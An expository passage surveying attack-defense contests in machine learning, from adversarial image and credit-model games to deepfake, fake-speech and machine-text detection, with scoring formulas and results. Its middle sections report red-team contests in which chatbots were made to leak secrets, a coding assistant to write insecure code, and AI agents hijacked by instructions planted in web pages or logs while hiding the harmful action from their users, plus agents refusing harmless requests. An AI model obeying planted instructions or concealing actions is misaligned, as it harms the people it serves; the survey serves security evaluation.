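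The winners of the blind contest had claimed security only against attackers unaware of the defense, so it may seem unfair to judge them by attackers who could see everything. Uesato and colleagues describe the winners' method as real progress against black-box attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues call black-box security a reasonable and more achievable goal for deployed systems. Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker will suspect a defense and try to get around it. In their experience, defenses that fail against attackers with full knowledge tend to fail against attackers with less.

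The winning defense held up against nearly all the blind attacks, but one still fooled it on 88% of the images, so an attacker did not need full knowledge of the defense to beat it. How much the blind result matters in practice depends mostly on how long a defense can stay unknown, and the published sample defense lost 18 points in two months.

The contest's time limit also protected defenders. The winning non-targeted attack typically took 423 of the 500 seconds allowed for a batch, or about four seconds per image, and the third-place attack took 497. Athalye and colleagues think artificial limits on an attacker's computing make little sense, because a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. If the offense-defense balance is defined by cost, a tenfold increase in computing would matter, but only slightly when the attack takes a few seconds.

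### A stricter contest in 2018

GeekPwn, an organizer of hacking contests, ran a sequel in 2018 with the same three tracks, as described in *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper by a team that took second and third place in its non-targeted track. Attackers still could not see the defenses. But the limit on pixel changes was 32 steps, twice the largest in 2017, and a defense now got credit for an image only if it labeled that image correctly under every attack:

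$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\{d(a(I_k))=y_k\}$$

The 2018 score can never be higher than the 2017 worst-case score, and it can be much lower. If one attack fools a defense on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the 2017 worst-case score is 50% and the 2018 score is zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend the 2018 method because a real attacker can choose a different attack for each image.

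In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied the new rule to the 2017 winner, using the five best attacks from 2017, whose code is public. The winner classified 0.04% of the images correctly. Part of that drop is due to the larger limit, since the winner had trained for changes of up to 16 steps.

Most of the damage came from two attacks, apparently the ones that had finished fourth and fifth in 2017. Without them, the winner got 13.4%. The fourth-place team, unlike the others, trained a neural network to produce the changes. It came first in an outside analysis that gave extra weight to beating strong defenses, which the official ranking did not.

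In the 2018 contest, the entry by Xie and colleagues won with 50.6% accuracy against 48 attacks. The runner-up got 40.8%, and the rest of the more than 20 entries got under 10%, many under 1%. Two members of the winning group had been on the 2017 runner-up team. This time, the group used adversarial training and added parts to the network to suppress the disturbance that altered images cause.

Their new defense also held up much better against attackers who knew it. With a limit of 16 steps, a full-knowledge attack left it with 40.4% accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates its robustness, because the attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error.

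The defense took a lot of computing power. Xie and colleagues trained one of their models for about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. The defense also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A version with the new parts got 65.3% of them right, compared with 79.1% for the same network with ordinary training.

### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues could not break in 2018, is still the main defense against altered images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and can change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best model classifies 73.7% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 44.0% for a well-known 2018 method. An ordinary classifier gets 94.8% of the unaltered pictures right and none of the altered ones.

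The leaderboard's operators lower a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack, so attackers effectively move last, unlike in 2017. One entry scored 75.3% on the standard attacks and now has 73.1%, which puts it in second place.

A perfect score is probably out of reach, even for people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading model, includes a small study in which people labeled about 90% of the altered pictures correctly. In about a tenth of the pictures, the changes had gone so far that the original label no longer fit. In the paper's projections, accuracy levels off at about the same place as models and training sets grow. The leading model, which was trained on 300 million synthetic images, therefore has roughly 16 points left to gain.

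Models are harder to defend on larger photographs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 186 hardened models, including 30 for ImageNet. Those 30 average 46.7% accuracy under attack with a limit of 4 steps. The 2017 winner averaged 95.3% with limits of 4 to 16 steps, but its attackers could not see it and its photographs were probably easier.

Ordinary classifiers become more robust to attack only slowly as models and training datasets grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 leading vision models with six kinds of black-box attack, including random changes and masks over parts of the picture. Ten times more training data cut the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets were more robust than others trained on far more data.

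Hardening a model against attack also tends to make it less accurate on unaltered images. The hardened ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey classify 73.1% of unaltered photographs correctly, on average 8.5 percentage points less than ordinary models of the same design. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as insurance, but that a loss of 10 could make a model unusable.

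## Contests where attackers can test the defenses first

The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 was about altered pictures, like the blind NIPS contest the year before, but its attackers could query each classifier up to 1,000 times per picture. They saw only the label it returned, not the model's confidence or inner workings. Brendel and colleagues, who ran the 2018 challenge, thought defenders had a much easier job in the blind contest, because attackers there had to make images that would work against as many models as possible.

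The contest set no limit on how much a picture could change, and it scored models by the smallest changes that fooled them. The organizers measured the size $d$ of a change as the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel differences. Let $S$ be the set of test pictures, $A_5$ the five best attacks, and $\hat{s}_a$ the version of picture $s$ that attack $a$ produced. Then a model's score was

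$$\text{score}(m)=\operatorname*{median}_{s\in S}\;\min_{a\in A_5} d(s,\hat{s}_a)$$

Higher scores were better. Using the median makes the score more lenient than a worst-case score, because a model that attackers could fool with an invisible change on 49% of the pictures could score as well as a model without that weakness.

The defense track drew 352 participants, and the two attack tracks drew 96 and 63. The three winning models resisted attack substantially better than the organizers' sample models. The winning attacks, using 1,000 queries, came much closer than the sample attacks to matching an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Against attackers with full knowledge, the winning models kept only a small part of their advantage. Brendel and colleagues concluded that a company should not feel safe just because it hides its model or limits queries.

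One rule helped the attackers by requiring each classifier to judge every picture separately, with no memory of earlier ones, and to always give the same answer to the same input. A real service could block an account that sent a thousand nearly identical pictures.

### A credit model, known and unknown

A contest on bank data shows more precisely how much knowing the model helps attackers. *Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts from a customer's transactions whether the customer will fail to repay a loan. Attackers could change up to ten transactions per customer, about 3% of the record. They tried to lower the model's AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid.

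In the first stage, 58 participants attacked one unprotected model with full access to it. Within about two weeks, they cut its AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25. At 0.25, the model rates a defaulter as safer than a non-defaulter three times out of four. In a parallel defense track, 42 participants hardened the same model against a weak sample attack. The ten best from each track then entered a tournament, each with one attack and one defense, and the attackers did not know the models they faced. In the tournament, AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average.

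Part of that difference must come from the defenses, since the tournament models were hardened and the first model was not. But Zaytsev and colleagues also ran tests that separate the two effects. The unprotected model had an AUC of 0.70 on untouched data. An attack tuned on that model cut its AUC to 0.40, but even without a defense, its AUC fell only to 0.69 under an attack tuned on a different type of model.

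Zaytsev and colleagues call concealment the most effective defense and advise a bank whose model leaks to act quickly, because attackers may need only two weeks. The winning defense kept its AUC above 0.71 against all seven attacks in the later tests. However, all seven were guided by other models, so nobody knows how much of that result depended on concealment.

### Chatbots with a secret

In the 2024 SaTML contest, attackers could practice on each defended chatbot without limit before the scored attempts began. Debenedetti and colleagues report that 163 teams registered and 39 submitted a total of 72 defenses. Only 44 defenses passed the check that the chatbot was still useful. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two language models from 2023.

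Attackers got the secret out of all 44 defenses, but in only 5,461 of 137,063 conversations (4%). Of the 65 attacking teams, 30 never got a secret. The data cover 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defense, and the team succeeded in 610 of them (51%). The attackers' success rate was therefore 4%, 51% or 100%, depending on whether one counts conversations, pairings or defenses. The rate for defenses is the most relevant to a company with one secret and many curious users.

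The scoring rules put a price on attempts. A team that extracted the secret within ten guesses received

$$\bigl(\max(0,\;1050-50c)+b\bigr)\times 0.85^{\,n}$$

points. Here $c$ is the number of scored conversations the team needed, $b$ is a bonus of up to 200 for being early, and $n$ is the number of teams that eventually broke the same defense. If two teams broke a defense, and the first of them needed three conversations, it earned about 795 points. The organizers ranked defenders by $0.85^{\,n}$, so a defense that five teams broke was worth 0.44 and one that ten teams broke was worth 0.20.

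These rules reward a defender for resisting most teams, even if a few get through. They leave out most of the attackers' work, though, because practice conversations didn't affect the score. Counting practice, the teams held about 225 conversations for every pairing in which they got a secret.

Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the conversations where they succeeded and 6% of those where they failed, so a test that allows a single message makes a defense look better than it is. Six of the seven best defenses ran on Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions. One of the winning teams thought GPT-3.5 was harder to manipulate but, once manipulated, more useful for getting around the filters.

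### Defenses that have to stay useful

In Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, five university teams hardened a coding assistant that Amazon had built for the contest, while five others wrote programs to attack it (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, with up to five prompts in each. From the second tournament on, attackers first got 200 unscored conversations with each defender. Their programs could adapt based on these conversations, but the teams could not change the programs by hand.

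To penalize needless refusals, the organizers also measured how much of the original assistant's usefulness each defense kept, and scored

$$\text{score}=\text{share of attacks stopped}\times\left(\frac{\text{usefulness}}{100}\right)^{4}$$

Because usefulness is raised to the fourth power, a defense that loses 10% of its usefulness loses 34% of its score. In the first tournament, one team stopped 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of the usefulness. It scored 27.1 and finished behind a team that stopped 50.3% of attacks and lost no usefulness. The scoring also penalized attackers for repeating similar attacks.

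The results over three tournaments, averaged over the five defenders, were:

| Tournament | Attacks stopped | Usefulness kept | Conversations that produced insecure code | Conversations that produced help with a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 97.1% | 27.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 98.4% | 20.8% | 3.6% |

The share of attacks that defenders stopped rose only a little, but the loss of usefulness caused by their defenses almost disappeared. Defenders also learned to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, partly by training on the conversations in which they had lost. Insecure code was harder to prevent because an assistant cannot simply refuse to write code and has to notice small differences between safe and unsafe programs. The table cannot show how much the practice conversations helped attackers, because both sides were improving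 at the same time.

As in the blind contests, results varied widely around the average. In the third tournament, the strongest attacking team succeeded in 59% of its conversations and the next in 26%. The top-ranked defender stopped 85.4% of attacks overall but only 55.5% of those from the strongest team. The third-place defender stopped 75.0% overall and 61.5% of the strongest team's, the best result against that team, and would have ranked first by worst-case score.

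Sahai and colleagues point out that they never ranked attackers against defenders. Each team competed only with others on its own side. In *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*, Amazon named the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign the winning defender and Purdue University the winning attacker. Rankings also swung widely between tournaments. The organizers attributed this to defenders training on the attacks that had hurt them most, which made it harder for attackers who did well in one round to do well in the next.

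Amazon's *Call for Proposals* described a plan for the 2026 contest in which attackers' programs would also have to act as ordinary users building applications with the assistant. Part of the attackers' score would depend on how useful those applications were.

### Public contests on AI agents

The largest recent contests have had no defending teams. Their targets are AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, a payment system or a code editor on someone's behalf. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to make agents running on 22 models break their own rules in 44 scenarios. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to commit every kind of violation in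 the contest.

The prize money totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack. This understates the cost of an attack because most of the labor was unpaid. Gray Swan counted 161 prize winners, and some of the money went to people who caught agents refusing harmless requests.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organizers reported a success rate of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions, which could each include many attempts. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or a log file, and in 5.7% when they talked to the agent directly. Security researchers call planting instructions this way indirect prompt injection, and NIST also uses the term agent hijacking.

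A second contest covered only planted instructions and added a condition that the agent's final answer to its user show no sign of the harmful action it had carried out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Attackers succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Some models withstood every attempt in some of the 41 scenarios, whereas no model had done so in any scenario in the 2025 contest.

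More capable models were not reliably safer in either contest. The 2026 study found only a weak link between capability and resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both very capable and very vulnerable.

Attackers in the second contest knew more than they usually would. They could read the whole conversation up to their turn and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

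However, it is an upper bound only for the effort that participants actually made. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose in step with the number of attempts until the contest closed, so more attempts would probably have produced more successes. The organizers removed exact copies of an attack, but participants could keep submitting variations on one that already worked, so the steady rise does not mean that the models have an unlimited number of weaknesses.

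The models in these two contests date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer the strongest. Gray Swan has since repeated the second contest several times, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also begun a three-week bounty program for attacks on agents running in the software companies use to deploy them.

### What a solve rate measures

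In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest in which players tried to get past the protections of AI systems in 11 tasks. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) found in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that 98% of active players solved the first task and 34% solved the last, which had several layers of protection. These results could be read as a win for attackers on the first task and for defenders on the last.

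Much of the gap depends on which players are counted. "Active" players were those who had solved at least one task, so almost all of them would have solved the easiest. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first task and 15% solved the last.

Effort also matters. Of the 217 active players, 47 never opened the last task, and 74 of the 170 who opened it (44%) solved it. The success rate was 59% among the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks, while only one of the 46 other players who tried the last task solved it.

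The organizers also decided how many layers each task had, and they wanted the tasks to be solvable. Adding or removing a layer would have changed the solve rate without indicating whether attackers or defenders are ahead in general. Nobody was defending the tasks during the contest, so a hole the first player found was still there for the seventy-fourth.

A 44% solve rate would be far too high for a real system. If five people picked at random from those 170 each attacked it, the chance of at least one getting in would be about 94%. The simpler protections also failed quickly, with half of the active players solving their first task within about 19 minutes of starting one.

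### The case for partial protection

Defenders can reply that imperfect protection is enough if it makes attacks cost more than they are worth, which is what counts when the balance is defined by cost. Bozdemir and colleagues take this view of their last task, where layered protection frustrated even skilled players. After seeing every defense fail, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest looking for defenses that make a model's weaknesses systematically more expensive to exploit.

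The 2026 agent contest gives a rough idea of how much more effort it takes to attack a stronger model. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 200 to succeed against a model where 0.5% of attempts work, about 17 times as many as the 12 or so needed against one where 8.5% work. But the average participant in that contest made 585 attempts, so 200 is not many.

Attackers can also share what they find. After the 2025 contest, the organizers collected successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attack was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten were enough to produce nearly all of them on most models. The first attacker may need a lot of effort to find a weakness, but later ones need very little to use it, at least until the developer fixes it. In the 2026 contest, some strategies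 worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

The defenders' argument is stronger outside contests, where attackers risk getting caught. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $q$ the chance that the operator notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker then gets in before the operator reacts with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

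With $q$ at 1%, this is about 90% against the weakest model in the 2026 contest and about 33% against the strongest. With $q$ at zero, as in the contest, an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets past both. An attacker who can easily open new accounts faces a $q$ close to zero, so the value of a resistant model depends heavily on how well its operator can recognize a returning attacker.

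## Contests where forgers and detectors take turns

In the DeepFake Game Competition of 2021, Peng and colleagues had forgers and detector teams take turns, a week at a time. The competition therefore shows more clearly than Amazon's tournaments how much each side gains from seeing the other's latest work.

All teams worked from Celeb-DF, a public collection of 590 genuine videos and 5,639 videos with swapped faces. The organizers reserved 518 of these videos for testing. Detector teams could train only on the remaining videos and on fakes they made from them. The organizers assigned every forger the same 1,000 face swaps, specifying for each the video frame and the person whose face should appear in it.

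The forgers moved first. The detectors then had to separate the forgers' latest pictures from 1,000 genuine ones, and each detector's score was its average AUC over all the forgers on the leaderboard. Each participant could submit ten entries a day and see the scores, so both sides could test their work against the other's latest. In the last week, the detector teams submitted 1,050 entries.

A forger's score had four parts:

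$$S = \text{similarity}+\text{cleanness}+\text{likeness}+2\,(1-\overline{\text{AUC}})$$

Similarity is how closely the fake matches the original picture, and cleanness falls as the picture gets noisier. A face-recognition program measures likeness by comparing the new face with the person it should show. $\overline{\text{AUC}}$ is the average AUC of the opposing detectors on that forger's pictures.

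| Week | Who moved | Entries on the leaderboard | Best score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forgers | 4 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 2 | Detectors | 15 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Forgers | 10 | 2.58 | 2.39 |
| 4 | Detectors | 27 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 5 | Forgers | 21 | 2.83 (later 2.42) | 2.37 (later 2.15) |
| 6 | Detectors | 28 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

### The best detector and the typical one

The best detector's score recovered from 0.85 to 0.94 in the last week, while the typical detector's score fell every time and ended not far above chance. The high scores in the second week were probably partly due to weak opposition, since only four forgers were on the leaderboard and the best of them barely beat the median.

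A defender needs only one good detector, so the recovery at the top would matter more than the median if the defender could tell in advance which detector would be good. The contest results suggest that this is hard. When Peng and colleagues ran the final detectors on two other collections of fakes, the best AUCs were 0.68 and 0.73, and detectors that had done well in the contest were hardly more likely than the others to do well (the correlations were 0.07 and 0.19). The 0.94 is also somewhat inflated, because the organizers took the final ranking from the leaderboard that teams had been probing all week instead of using a separate hidden test set.

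The forgers' scores fell when the detectors moved last. The forgers made their last pictures against the detectors from week 4. When the organizers scored the same pictures against the detectors from week 6, the best score fell from 2.83 to 2.42. Only the evasion part of the score can have changed. The entry that had scored 2.83 therefore lost at least 0.41 points, so the detectors' average AUC against it rose by at least 0.2. The median score fell by 0.22, which corresponds to an AUC rise of about 0.1. Since the typical detector ended with an AUC of 0.60, the detectors from week 4 were probably close to guessing on those pictures.

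If the contest had stopped after five weeks, forgers would have seemed well ahead. The best detectors caught up in the sixth week, and a seventh might have reversed the result again.

Detector teams gained by anticipating the forgers. The top three all trained on their own imitations of what forgers might send, and two of them added adversarial examples. Two of the three best forger teams were also among the three best detector teams. The top two detectors from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge had trained on far more data, but not for these fakes, and scored only 0.68 and 0.70 against them. Peng and colleagues concluded that information about the opponent can help more than a more complicated model.

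### The 2022 edition

*DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a second edition that used video. The organizers filmed 40 paid volunteers acting out lines from well-known films and paired them by sex, age and ethnic group. Forgers then swapped the faces within each pair, with the volunteers' consent. Over three rounds, 11 forger teams, including the organizers, submitted 35 sets of 80 clips.

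Twenty-five teams entered detectors, under rules that removed much of the advantage of moving last. The teams could not train on the contest's videos or on fakes they had made privately, and could submit only two entries a day. The organizers then asked the leading teams for their code, and eight provided it.

They tested these eight detectors on two hidden sets. One contained clips made by the same forgers but with different faces. The other contained face swaps from YouTube and four consumer apps, along with genuine clips, mostly from films and television.

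| Detector team | AUC on the public set | AUC on the same forgers, new faces | AUC on apps and YouTube | AUC on both hidden sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HanChen | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| OPDAI | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| guanjz | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| jiachenlei | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| wany | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| leobryan | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| xwj | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
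| walk_at_zoo | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The median AUC was 0.95 on the public set, 0.90 on new faces and 0.83 on the clips from apps and YouTube. As far as anyone knows, the people who made the app and YouTube clips were not trying to beat these detectors, yet most detectors did worse on those clips than on clips from forgers who were trying to. Unfamiliar material seems to be a bigger problem for detectors than deliberate evasion.

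Some detectors failed on the genuine clips in that set, which were also unfamiliar. The detector from walk_at_zoo scored best on the contestants' fakes with new faces, but it labeled 83% of the genuine film and television clips as fake.

Across both hidden sets, even the winning detector missed 22% of the fakes and flagged 13% of the genuine clips as fake. If one in a thousand videos on a website were fake, a detector with those error rates would flag about 160 genuine videos for every fake it caught.

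Peng and colleagues concluded that the best detectors still struggle with the best fakes and with unfamiliar kinds of material. In the final round, the three winning detectors on average rated two of the forgers' entries as slightly more likely to be genuine than fake. Adversarial noise, which many forgers had used in 2021, appeared in only four entries and seemed to help little. The organizers suspect that video compression weakens the noise.

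### Fake speech

Another group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run similar games with speech. In the first, *ADD 2022* (Yi, Fu and colleagues, 2022), forgers had to produce fake clips of ten speakers reading a given set of texts. The speakers came from a public collection of Mandarin recordings. A forger's score was the percentage of times detectors classified its clips as genuine, over all clips and detectors. The best of the 14 forger teams scored 93.8%, and the average was 56.1%.

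The organizers scored each detector by its equal error rate, which is the share of fakes it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine clips. Guessing gives 50%. In the first round, detectors faced only the organizers' fakes, and the lowest error rate was 8.3%. In the second round, the organizers added clips from the forger teams, and the lowest rate was 11.0%.

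The best detector had an error rate of 11%, yet a forger got through 94% of the time. These figures are compatible because only 4,000 of the 116,861 clips in the second test were new, so the detectors' scores mostly reflect the organizers' own material.

The average error rate that Yi and colleagues report is also misleading. It rose from 20.7% to 43.1%, but it counts every missing entry as a 100% error rate, and 12 teams skipped the second round. Among the 19 teams that entered both rounds, the average rose only from 13.5% to 16.1%.

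The next edition, described in *ADD 2023* by Yi, Tao and colleagues (2023), had two rounds for both sides, and the organizers published a detector for the forgers to target in the second. Fooling this detector counted for 24% of a forger's final score, and fooling the other teams' detectors counted for the rest. The forgers' clips also made up much more of the test than before, 36% of the fakes in each round according to *ADD 2023* by Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2024).

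Publishing the detector did not help most forgers. In the second round, the 11 teams that submitted clips fooled the published detector 28% of the time on average and the other teams' detectors 33% of the time. One team fooled the published detector 77% of the time, but the same clips fooled the other detectors only 28% of the time.

For the detectors, the pattern from 2021 reversed. The average error rate of the 26 teams that entered both rounds fell from 34.7% to 31.4%, while the best team's rose from 11.6% to 13.1%. The genuine recordings also changed between rounds, so it is hard to say how much the forgers contributed to either change.

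A fairer test of the forgers is whether their clips were harder to catch than the other fakes, as they were in 2022. In the second round that year, the detectors missed 56% of the contestants' clips, compared with about 17% of all fakes. In the second round of 2023, both figures were about 33%, so clips made to beat detectors were no harder to catch than fakes from ordinary sources. That may be because the organizers chose harder fakes that year, including clips from ten commercial speech services.

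### Machine-written text

NIST applied the same idea to writing in a 2024 pilot. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that six teams built generators, programs that summarize about 25 news articles in at most 250 words. Eleven teams built detectors, which had to distinguish machine-written summaries from human-written ones. In the first round, the detectors faced summaries NIST had produced with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second and third rounds added the generator teams' entries, so the detectors moved last.

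*NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025) reports that detectors beat generators in 52% of matches in the first round, 56% in the second and 76% in the third.

This apparently steady progress was measured against a low bar for winning. A detector needed only an AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing, and high enough scores for machine-written text, so it could win even if it also gave high scores to most human writing.

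The mix of entries also changed. Five of the 11 detector teams had left by the third round, and one remaining team submitted 92 of that round's 161 entries. Nearly a third of the summaries in the last test had already appeared in earlier ones. Lee and Iyer warn that some entries were not real attempts, including one that gave every text the maximum score.

The results of a company that entered just one detector per round are better evidence of progress. Its AUC against GPT-4 was 0.94 in the first round and 0.997 in the third, when it did equally well against entries from five of the six generator teams. Another team's detector had an AUC of 0.008 against one generator, so it got nearly every comparison backwards. Iyer and colleagues conclude that some generators could deceive most detectors and some detectors could catch almost all generators.

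### Fooling detectors and fooling people

A criminal who imitates a relative's voice on the phone has to convince a person and may never face a detector. Someone who posts fake videos on a large platform may have to fool both viewers and a detector. The contests differ in how much they reward fooling people and how much they reward evading detectors.

| Contest | Points for fooling detectors | Points for realism |
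|---|---|---|
| DeepFake Game Competition 2021 | One of four parts of the score, with double weight | Three automatic measures |
| DeepFake Game Competition 2022 | Up to 10 of 35 | Up to 25, from human raters |
| ADD 2022 | The whole score | None, but clips had to be intelligible and resemble the speaker |
| ADD 2023 | The whole score | None |
| NIST text pilot 2024 | The basis for judging success | None for fooling human readers |

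In 2022, Peng and colleagues had five raters grade each clip for overall realism, video quality, facial expression, mouth movement and likeness. The raters were graduate students from the organizers' lab who knew deepfakes well and knew the clips were fake. Their grades measure the quality of the forgeries, but not whether an unsuspecting viewer would have believed them.

Evasion still decided many places in the ranking. In the final round, the raters gave the organizers' baseline 19.6 points and the winning entry 19.8. But the winner earned 5.0 points for evading detectors, while the baseline earned 2.6 and finished seventh of 16. Clips that looked more realistic to the raters also tended to fool detectors more, but the correlation was about 0.6, so the two skills overlap only in part.

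In a 2025 pilot, NIST extended its program to images. It asked generators for realistic images that match a written description and again judged them by how well detectors could pick them out (NIST, 2025). In October 2026, NIST listed challenges on text and on image watermarks as under way, with images and audio to follow, but had published results only from the 2024 pilot.

The new text challenge is the first in the program to score persuasion. NIST's *GenAI* page for 2026 describes a third role, the prompter, who writes instructions for other teams' generators. Some instructions must produce accurate text, and others misleading but believable text. NIST wants to use the misleading texts to train detectors. Detectors will have to judge whether a machine wrote a text and predict what share of the public would believe its main message. NIST scheduled a dry run for September and October 2026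 and had not yet set dates for the main rounds.

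## Detector contests with forgeries supplied by the organizers

In most detector contests, the organizers make or collect the fakes themselves, and every detector faces the same ones. This makes scores easy to compare, and the organizers usually know how each fake was made. But nobody is trying to beat the detectors, so a score measures how well a detector handles the forgeries that the organizers thought of and could produce. A determined forger might do better.

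### MediFor's forgeries

DARPA's MediFor program funded teams to build tools for judging whether an image or video is authentic. NIST tested the tools every year from 2017 to 2020 in a contest first called the Nimble Challenge and later the Media Forensics Challenge. Ten teams took part in the first year and 25 in the second.

The people who made the forgeries used ordinary editing programs such as Photoshop, and a recording tool logged each step. The log was needed because working out afterwards how someone altered a picture is nearly impossible. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) report in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* that hand-made forgeries were about 30% of the 2018 test material. Software produced the rest, either by adding variations to the hand-made ones or by generating forgeries from scratch.

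Some detectors did better on hand-made forgeries and others on automatic ones, so a different mixture of forgeries could have changed the ranking. But one team had the best detector for every kind.

The organizers could not come close to covering everything a forger might do. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*, considered a test of 70 editing operations at two settings each, with 125 examples of every combination. That takes 17,500 images if each forgery uses one operation. But forgers usually combine several, and with four in a row the number is

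$$70^4\times 2\times 125\approx 6\ \text{billion}$$

Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for defenders to come out ahead is that they cover every point of attack. That condition is hard to meet when even the people designing the test could not list all the points.

### Four years of scores

The main task was to decide whether a single image or video had been altered in any way. The table shows the best results from the first, second and last years among detectors that could use only the file's content and had to judge every item. The first year's figures come from *MediFor Nimble Challenge Evaluation 2017* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2017).

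| Measure | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: AUC | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Images: share of forgeries caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine images | – | 47% | 44% |
| Videos: AUC | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Videos: share of forgeries caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos | – | 12% | 27% |

(The 44% belongs to the runner-up in 2020, whose AUC was almost the same as the winner's.)

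Image detectors' scores rose in the first year and then leveled off, while video detectors' scores barely rose until the last two years. Both trends are uncertain evidence of progress because each year's test used new material and different detectors. An AUC that stays at about 0.8 could mean that detectors stopped improving, or that they improved about as fast as the forgeries became harder. Some of the gain in video probably came from more teams working on it, since only two entered video detectors in 2017 and nine did in 2020.

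A high AUC can be misleading. In the table, the best video detector of 2020 had a much higher AUC than the best image detectors but caught fewer forgeries at the 5% setting. AUC averages over all possible settings, including ones no newsroom or platform would use because they flag half of all genuine videos.

Detectors that could also read the file's metadata, such as its header, did far better. The best one, from the University of Florence, had an AUC of 0.987 and caught 94% of forged videos at the same 5% setting. Of all MediFor's results, this one probably depends most on the absence of a live opponent, because a forger who knew that a detector relied on metadata could try to change it without altering the picture.

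The organizers did test some of what a careful forger would do. In one 2020 study, they blurred images and then hid the blurring in two steps, first by restoring the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves and then by also imitating the traces of a camera model. They ranked the three versions from easiest to hardest to detect, and the average rank rose from 1.4 for plain blur to 2.0 after the first step and 2.5 after the second. But they used standard techniques and did not adjust them to any particular detector.

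NIST also let detectors skip images, since a tool that checks the lighting on faces is no use for a landscape. In 2017, a detector from Binghamton University had an AUC of 0.51 over all images, which is close to guessing, but 0.85 on the 8% it did not skip. Such a tool is valuable to an analyst who has one important picture and many tools to try on it, but it is less useful against a forger who knows the tool and can make the kind of picture it skips.

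Detectors were much better at recognizing that a file had been altered than at finding where. NIST scored their maps of altered areas on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best average for images was 0.26 in 2018 and 0.25 in 2020. In 2020, the best of seven teams scored 0.003 at finding the altered stretch of a video. An investigator or a court would therefore have had a score indicating that a file was suspicious but little evidence to support it.

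In another task, systems avoided the problem by looking for the original pictures. They searched a collection of about a million images for the ones a suspicious image came from and others related to it. The best system found 71% of them within its first 200 results in 2017, and the best found 90% within its first 300 in 2018, a slightly easier test. Finding the source is better proof than any score, but it works only if the source is in the collection. It may also work less well as forgers rely more on AI. In 2020, all three systems had more trouble tracing images altered with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an early kind of image-generating AI.

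In 2018, NIST held what Lee and colleagues believe was the first test of detectors on forgeries made with GANs. The best AUC was 0.79 for images and 0.74 for video. Lee and colleagues advise caution because many of the forgeries also contained ordinary editing, so a detector could have caught them without recognizing anything the AI had done.

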